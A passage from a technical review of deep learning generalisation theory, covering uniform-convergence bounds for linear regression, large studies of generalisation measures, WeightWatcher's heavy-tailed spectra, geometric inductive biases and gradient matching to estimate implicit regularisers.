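Under the theorem, a bound can still be tight if it specifies which distributions it applies to, or if it assumes something about the algorithm that rules out the trade-off. In *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025) took the second approach. They found that algorithms have no tight bounds if certain biases make them unstable, but do have them if their loss is stable enough when the training data change.

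### What the covariance adds

Koehler and colleagues showed that uniform convergence can explain benign overfitting in linear regression with Gaussian inputs. They applied it only to weight vectors that fit the training data exactly and have length at most B. This rules out the flipped-dataset argument, because a classifier that gets every flipped example wrong does not fit the flipped dataset.

Koehler and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every weight vector in this class has a test error of at most about

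B² tr(Σ)/n,

where tr(Σ) is the sum of the input variances. The correction factor tends to 1 as n grows. This precision is essential. The test error includes the unavoidable σ², so a bound that was twice too large would leave an apparent excess error of σ² however much data there was. Earlier results for general distributions had large constants and logarithmic factors.

When a few directions are much stronger than the rest, the bound can use the sum S of the weak variances in place of tr(Σ). The earlier spectrum of ten strong and a million weak directions has S = 10. With 1,000 examples, σ² = 1, and true weights of length 1 that lie in the strong directions, the minimum-norm solution has a squared length of about 100, almost all of it from fitting noise. The main term of the bound is then 100 × 10/1,000 = 1.0, and the true test error is about 1.01. With the full trace of 20, the main term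 would be 2.0.

The proved guarantee is much weaker at this size. Its corrections contain a constant that may be as large as 66. With that value and ten strong directions, the theorem would require more than 43,000 examples. The result therefore explains why the excess error vanishes in the limit, but it doesn't give a usable estimate for a small dataset.

Koehler and colleagues explain why this does not contradict Bartlett and Long. Their bound uses the training error being zero, which model-dependent bounds are not allowed to do. It also limits the total test error, so calculating the excess error from it would require knowing the noise level.

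The bound needs little information about the inputs. The average squared length of the training inputs estimates tr(Σ), and the same average after removing the strong directions estimates S. If the inputs are known to be Gaussian, the weights and the training set are therefore almost enough to calculate the main term. This depends heavily on the Gaussian assumption, because it excludes a finite set of repeated inputs.

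The bound also implies that, when overfitting is benign, the worst-case test error for a weight vector α times as long as the minimum-norm solution is about α²σ². A solution 10% longer than the minimum-norm solution could have an error of about 1.21σ², and one twice as long about 4σ². Approximate results, such as the factor-of-two guarantee for a single ReLU neuron, are therefore too weak for this kind of argument when labels are noisy, even if the same formula held for ReLU.

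Koehler and colleagues extended their method to other norms. For the interpolating solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights, they proved that the excess error can vanish with noisy labels, but their examples require the number of weights to grow faster than exponentially with n. They expect the Euclidean bound to hold for many non-Gaussian inputs, and they left its extension to deep networks as an open problem.

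### What the theorems leave open

*the other paper that killed deep learning theory* describes Nagarajan and Kolter's results as devastating for attempts to explain deep learning with generalisation bounds. According to the essay, a successful explanation must depend on the algorithm and the data much more strongly than norm bounds do, and nobody has found one in almost a decade. In a follow-up, *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, the author is more positive about theories of very wide networks, but still considers the results damning for the older uniform-convergence and PAC-Bayes approaches.

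This verdict is fair for the norm bounds that Nagarajan and Kolter tested, but too strong for uniform convergence in general, given what Koehler and colleagues proved for linear regression. Research on bounds for networks also continues, and Li and Xu (2026), for example, propose a theory for fully connected networks that learn their own features in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*.

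Bartlett and Long's theorem covers only one algorithm, minimum-norm linear regression, and only bounds that must hold for a broad family of distributions. A bound for a narrower family, or one that uses the training error, could be tight. The proof also uses a different distribution for each sample size, and Bartlett and Long do not know whether this is necessary. On a single fixed distribution, a model-dependent bound might still become tight as the sample grows. Gastpar and colleagues' theorems do not need the distribution to change with sample size, but they concern classification without noise, so they do not settle the question for regression.

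None of these theorems prevents a loose bound from ranking models correctly. A bound that was always 50 times too large would still be lower for the better of two networks. Bartlett and Long's two problems rule out a ranking by weights and sample size that works across all datasets, because nearly the same values would go with very different errors. This result doesn't address ranking networks trained on the same dataset. Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments are more relevant to that case, since the bounds ranked networks trained with small batches as much worse when they were slightly better. *Position* (2025) argues that many generalisation measures are fragile, but how well they rank networks has to be tested experimentally.

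The theorems also do not apply to held-out data. With 10,000 examples not used to train or choose the model, the observed error rate is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one with 95% confidence, however many weights the model has. Gastpar and colleagues note that such a measurement gives little insight into why an algorithm generalises, whereas a good bound would predict its behaviour under a wide range of conditions.

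## How well do measures computed from trained networks predict generalisation in practice?

In large experiments, some measures rank networks by generalisation fairly well on average, but none does so under every change of architecture, training method and dataset. Measures that use the training data as well as the weights have usually done better than those that use the weights alone.

### Ranking thousands of networks

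Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Their main analysis varied seven settings: batch size, step size, depth, width, optimiser, weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. Three values for each setting gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks on CIFAR10. They stopped training every network at nearly the same training loss, because differences in loss would have helped to predict generalisation.

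They then ranked the networks by each of about 40 measures and compared the rankings with the true order of the generalisation gaps. Their first score, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A measure that reflected only a network's depth, and was otherwise random, would still score 0.362. The second score, Ψ, therefore compares only networks that differ in a single setting and averages the results over the seven settings. The same depth-based measure scores 0.11 on Ψ.

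| Measure | Information used | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Architecture | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Spectral-norm bound | Final weights, training margin | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Distance from initial weights | Final and initial weights | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Euclidean norm | Final weights | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Path norm | Final weights | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | Weights and training set | 0.31 | 0.29 |
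| Tolerance to relative weight changes | Weights and training set | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The last measure is based on how far the weights can move in the worst direction, relative to their own sizes, before the training error exceeds 10%. Networks whose weights can move only a little should have larger gaps. The measure ordered about 74% of all pairs correctly. On Ψ, it scored slightly higher than a ranking by the true gap with random errors of two percentage points added, which scored 0.49. However, that noisy ranking did much better on τ, scoring 0.71.

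The spectral-norm bound ranked about 77% of pairs in the wrong order. Deeper networks had smaller generalisation gaps but larger values of the bound. More dropout also tended to shrink the gap while increasing the norms.

Someone who knows how a network was trained may not need these measures. Among networks that differed only in dropout rate, ranking by that rate gave a τ of 0.97, compared with 0.27 for the path norm and 0.15 for the tolerance measure.

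### Averages and worst cases

A measure can do well on average and still fail systematically. If it is always right under nine kinds of change and always wrong under a tenth, its average error is only 10%, but it will mislead anyone who makes the tenth change every time. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues therefore judged each measure by its worst case (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020).

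Dziugaite and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR10 and SVHN with different widths, depths, step sizes and numbers of training examples. An environment consists of two configurations that differ in one respect, such as having three layers rather than four. Ten random seeds for each configuration give 100 pairs of networks, and the error in that environment is the share of pairs that the measure ranks wrongly. They discarded environments in which the difference in generalisation was mostly within the measurement noise. This left 328 of the 4,000 environments that varied width.

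For each of the 24 measures, there was at least one environment in which it ranked every pair wrongly. By this standard, a coin toss is better than any of them, since it is wrong only half the time everywhere. But the standard is severe, because one bad environment is enough to fail a measure that works in most others. The results for each kind of change are more informative:

- Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data. Some bounds based on products of matrix norms failed, mostly in shallow, narrow networks.
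- Measures based on norms were the most reliable when the step size changed.
- Every measure failed completely in some environments that varied depth, and many failed in most of them.
- Every measure had a worst-case error close to 100% when width changed.

In both studies, path norm and measures of tolerance to weight changes did well on average, and spectral norms did badly. On CIFAR10, Jiang and colleagues found several measures that predicted the effect of depth well, but Dziugaite and colleagues found none that was much better than chance on average. Most of the networks in the first study used dropout and those in the second did not, so a measure's success can depend on which other training methods are used.

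### Flatness as a predictor

The success of the tolerance measure supports the idea that flat solutions generalise better, but it matters how one measures flatness. A single ReLU neuron with prediction vσ(wx), trained on the input 1 with label 1, gives the same prediction on every input whether its weights are v = w = 1 or v = 10, w = 0.1. With half the squared loss, the sharpness is v² + w², which is 2 for the first pair of weights and about 100 for the second.

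Sharpness can therefore change greatly while the predictions stay the same. A relative measure avoids this problem because changing each weight by a given percentage has the same effect in both cases. Jiang and colleagues also merged the normalisation layers into the neighbouring weights before measuring, since the split between them is similarly arbitrary.

The relative measures have limits too. Dziugaite and colleagues examined one based on random rather than worst-case changes. It predicted generalisation well when the depth rose from three layers to four, but failed completely from four to five. Almost all its failures with depth were on CIFAR10, where their smaller networks overfitted heavily.

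There are also theoretical reasons to doubt that flatness is enough for good generalisation. A network can memorise random labels for points on a sphere while staying almost as flat as possible, and larger training steps can reduce sharpness while making the weights larger. Flatness may still predict generalisation well for image classifiers trained in similar ways, where such extreme solutions may not occur.

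### Heavy-tailed spectra and WeightWatcher

The most developed case for predicting generalisation from weights alone is the theory of heavy-tailed self-regularisation, which Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney set out in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their open-source tool, WeightWatcher, needs no training or test data.

For each layer with weight matrix W, the tool computes the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are the squared singular values of W. If the entries of W are independent random numbers with finite variance, these eigenvalues fall within a predictable range. For a large square matrix with n rows and entries of variance 1/n, the range is 0 to 4. Training typically produces larger eigenvalues, and in many networks their density falls roughly like a power law,

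p(λ) ∝ λ^(−α).

A smaller exponent α means a heavier tail. If the tail has no upper cut-off, a tenth of its eigenvalues are more than ten times as large as its smallest one when α = 2, but only one in a thousand are when α = 4. WeightWatcher estimates α by maximum likelihood and chooses the start of the tail that gives the best fit, as *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (2026) describes.

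The theory associates values above about 6 with nearly random weights. According to *SETOL* (2025), which tries to give the theory a firmer basis, smaller values between 2 and 6 tend to go with better models, and 2 is a critical value. At 2, the mean of a power law without a cut-off becomes infinite, although any real layer has finitely many eigenvalues. Values below 2 may be a sign of overfitting, and *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) links them to falling test accuracy.

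In an early controlled experiment in *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models* (2019), reducing the batch size from 500 to 2 in a small image classifier gradually changed the spectra of its fully connected layers from random-like to heavy-tailed, while test accuracy rose. *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) applied the theory of heavy-tailed self-regularisation to large networks that others had trained, and reported that it predicted trends in their accuracy.

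Both results could have other explanations. Batch size may affect the spectrum and the accuracy separately, in which case the tail would be a by-product of good training and not a cause of good predictions. Networks trained by others usually differ in several ways at once, so a trend across them, like a high τ without a high Ψ, may not hold when only one factor changes.

The exponent α has one advantage over norms because it does not depend on the scale of W. Doubling W multiplies every eigenvalue of WᵀW by four but leaves α unchanged. However, α can also stay the same when the network is damaged. If Q is a rotation, replacing W by QW leaves WᵀW and therefore α unchanged, but it scrambles the signals that the next layer receives, so the network could perform no better than chance. The exponent can therefore be informative only about networks that ordinary training produces.

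Even then, α can mislead. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) compared standard models, which rescale the activations in each layer, with models that use a method called DyT to confine them to a fixed range. In the largest pair trained on 118 million tokens, 92.2% of the layers in the DyT model had α below 6, compared with 63.6% in the standard model, but the DyT model's validation loss was 27.9% higher. The paper attributes the higher loss to DyT making it harder to fit a large dataset. If so, α may have failed to detect poor fitting rather than a large generalisation gap, which is still a serious failure for a measure of overall model quality.

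*Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) studies why heavy tails arise in weight spectra, and notes that a power law with an exponential cut-off can describe these spectra more informatively than a pure power law. *HTMuon* (2026) modifies the Muon optimiser to encourage heavier tails, and *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) applies WeightWatcher's statistics to privacy. These papers show that researchers find the spectrum a convenient diagnostic, but not that it predicts generalisation across datasets.

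### Why weights can be informative within a family

Bartlett and Long proved that no bound computed from the weights can both hold for every dataset and be tight. Some measures computed from the weights, such as path norm, still rank networks by generalisation better than chance. One reason is that trained weights contain information about the training data. For example, when linear regression is trained by gradient descent from zero, the weight vector is a weighted sum of the training inputs.

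Dziugaite and colleagues give another example, the max-margin solution. Its length is 1 divided by the margin, so someone who sees only the weights can tell how well separated the training data were. The length is informative only because the training rule ties it to the data. Doubling the weights after training would double the length without changing any predicted class.

Comparisons also often hold the dataset fixed, so a ranking doesn't need to account for properties of the inputs that the weights don't reflect. In the earlier linear regression problem with ten strong and a million weak directions, 1,000 examples and a noise variance of 1, the squared length of the minimum-norm solution was about 100, and label noise added about 0.011 to the error. Reducing the noise variance to 0.25 lowers these figures to about 26 and 0.003. The length of the weights therefore ranks the two solutions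 correctly on this input distribution.

If the noise variance is again 1 and the million weak directions are replaced with 100,000 that have the same total variance of 10, the squared length is still about 100, but the error from label noise rises to about 0.02. Weight length does not reflect this increase because the increase depends on how the variance is spread over the inputs. Jiang and colleagues avoided comparisons of this kind by analysing CIFAR10 and SVHN separately, while Dziugaite and colleagues combined the two datasets.

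If the weights leave out something about the inputs, measures that use the inputs should do better. Entrants in a competition at the 2020 NeurIPS conference had to predict generalisation from trained networks and their training sets. Natekar and Sharma (2020) describe the winning entry, which used the data heavily, in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*. One of their measures compares how spread out each class is inside the network with how far apart the classes are. Another blends pairs of training images from the same class and counts how often the network misclassifies the blends.

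Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, later obtained better results on the competition's benchmark with a measure of distance to the decision boundary that accounts for where the data lie. The ordinary distance often had no strong relation to test performance. This fits the idea that a nearby boundary does little harm if real inputs never occur on the other side.

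### The same task in different directions

A more direct way to study dependence on the data is to change the inputs while keeping the task the same. In *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024) placed two classes on concentric circles in a plane within a high-dimensional space. All other directions contained only random noise. The researchers then varied the plane's orientation.

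A multilayer perceptron, in which every neuron receives every input coordinate, learned the circular boundary in any plane. ResNet18, a much larger convolutional network, usually failed to learn it in randomly chosen planes. It fitted the training examples by using the noise in other directions, so it did badly on new examples.

Rotating the plane leaves all inner products between inputs, and therefore the Gram matrix, unchanged. For a multilayer perceptron with Gaussian initial weights, rotating the inputs has the same effect as rotating the first layer's weights the other way, which does not change their distribution. The perceptron's average accuracy under gradient descent therefore cannot depend on the plane. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position, so its weights cannot compensate for an arbitrary rotation. For such networks, the Gram matrix omits some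 relevant information about the inputs.

An architecture can make a network's output insensitive to some directions in input space. In an extreme case, a network applies one linear filter that wraps around the edges of the image, then averages over all positions, so its output is always a multiple of the average pixel value. No amount of training can teach this network to tell whether the left half of an image is brighter than the right.

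To find the directions that a network favours, Movahedi and colleagues compute

G = E[∇ₓf (∇ₓf)ᵀ],

where ∇ₓf lists the slopes of the output with respect to each input coordinate. The average is over random initial weights and random inputs. For a ReLU multilayer perceptron, G is a multiple of the identity, so no direction has an advantage. Pooling and skip connections, which let signals bypass layers, can make it very uneven.

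They propose that training at first changes these sensitivities roughly in proportion to GSG, where S = XᵀX summarises the spread of the training inputs. If S is the same in two directions but G is 1 in the first and 0.1 in the second, the initial change is about 100 times as large in the first. They proved versions of this rule for simple networks with squared loss, and measurements on CIFAR10 images supported it for larger networks. The labels hardly matter at this stage, and the same early pattern appeared with random labels.

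The effect also occurred with real images. Movahedi and colleagues relabelled CIFAR10 images by their position along a chosen direction. The convolutional networks and a vision transformer still reached 100% training accuracy, but test accuracy fell as the corresponding eigenvalue of GSG decreased. In another experiment, either a straight boundary along one direction or a circular boundary in two others could separate the classes. The networks with uneven G used the simpler, straight boundary when its direction had a large value of G, but relied increasingly on the circular one as that value fell.

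These experiments show that one architecture can suit some input distributions and not others, but they do not show that the rule for choosing among weights that fit the training data changes with the data. Rotating the inputs also changes which weights fit, so a fixed function of ResNet18's weights could in principle explain every result.

### Estimating the penalty from gradients

Gradient matching, the method of Rudoler and colleagues, comes closer to testing this. Suppose the trained weights minimise the training loss L plus an unknown penalty R. At the minimum, the two gradients cancel:

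∇R = −∇L.

For example, suppose L = ½(w − 2)² and training stops at w = 1.5. The gradient of L is then −0.5 and the gradient of a penalty ½λw² is 1.5λ, so λ must be 1/3 for them to sum to zero. In a network with many weights, each weight gives one such equation, and the method finds the constants that come closest to satisfying them all.

Rudoler and colleagues first checked that the method could recover known penalties that they had added to the training loss of ReLU networks. It did so accurately when the penalties were of moderate strength. Next, they turned to early stopping in linear regression, where the penalty is implicit but theory gives the exact answer. After t steps of size η from zero, the weights are those that ridge regression would find if each principal direction of the training inputs had its own penalty,

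s / ((1 − ηs)^(−t) − 1),

where s is the variance of the inputs in that direction. After ten steps of size 0.1, the penalty is about 0.95 for a variance of 0.1, 0.54 for a variance of 1 and 0.02 for a variance of 4. The inputs therefore determine the penalty, and the labels do not affect it.

The model in the experiment had ten weights, so the full penalty matrix had 55 unknown entries, but a single training run gave only ten equations. Ten runs with the same inputs and different labels were enough to recover the matrix exactly. With a single run, Rudoler and colleagues fitted a diagonal matrix, which has only ten unknowns. That matrix was wrong, but retraining with it still reproduced the early-stopped weights. A penalty with as many constants as weights can nearly always match one run, much like the trivial regulariser that singles out whichever weights training returns.

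They then trained classifiers on MNIST with dropout rates from 0 to 50% and fitted a penalty on the squared length of the weights. The penalty's estimated strength rose with the dropout rate at every depth and width they tried, and the effect was largest in narrow networks. This agrees with earlier theory for linear models. Because the penalty had only one constant, the experiment measures only how much dropout resembles weight decay, not any other effects dropout may have.

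The same method could test whether a data-independent penalty is enough, by training on many datasets with different inputs, fitting a single set of constants to all the runs, and checking whether a mismatch remains. Rudoler and colleagues came close to this when they resampled the training examples for early stopping. Each resample had slightly different inputs and therefore a different true penalty, so no single matrix fitted them all exactly. They treated the remaining mismatch as a source of error in the estimate, but a data-dependent penalty would also produce such a mismatch.

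The method needs a different condition for models that fit their training data exactly. With squared loss, ∇L is then zero, so the equation reduces to ∇R = 0. Comparing individual training steps does not help with gradient flow either, since every step follows the loss gradient exactly. The appropriate condition is that ∇R is a weighted sum of the gradients of the predictions on the training examples, which must hold if R is lowest among the fitting solutions.

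Vardi and Shamir's ReLU neuron shows how this check would work. With γ = 5, training ends near (5, −1, −0.21). For a penalty of half the squared length, ∇R is this vector. The two active examples have prediction gradients (3, −1, 0) and (4, 2, 0), and the third has a zero gradient because the neuron is switched off for it. No combination of these gradients has −0.21 as its last entry, so the penalty correctly fails the check.

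If a shared penalty failed on a larger network, the chosen family of penalties might be too narrow. One could test for this by letting the constants depend on a few simple properties of the inputs, such as their variances, and checking whether the new penalty predicts the weights that training reaches on datasets not used to fit it.
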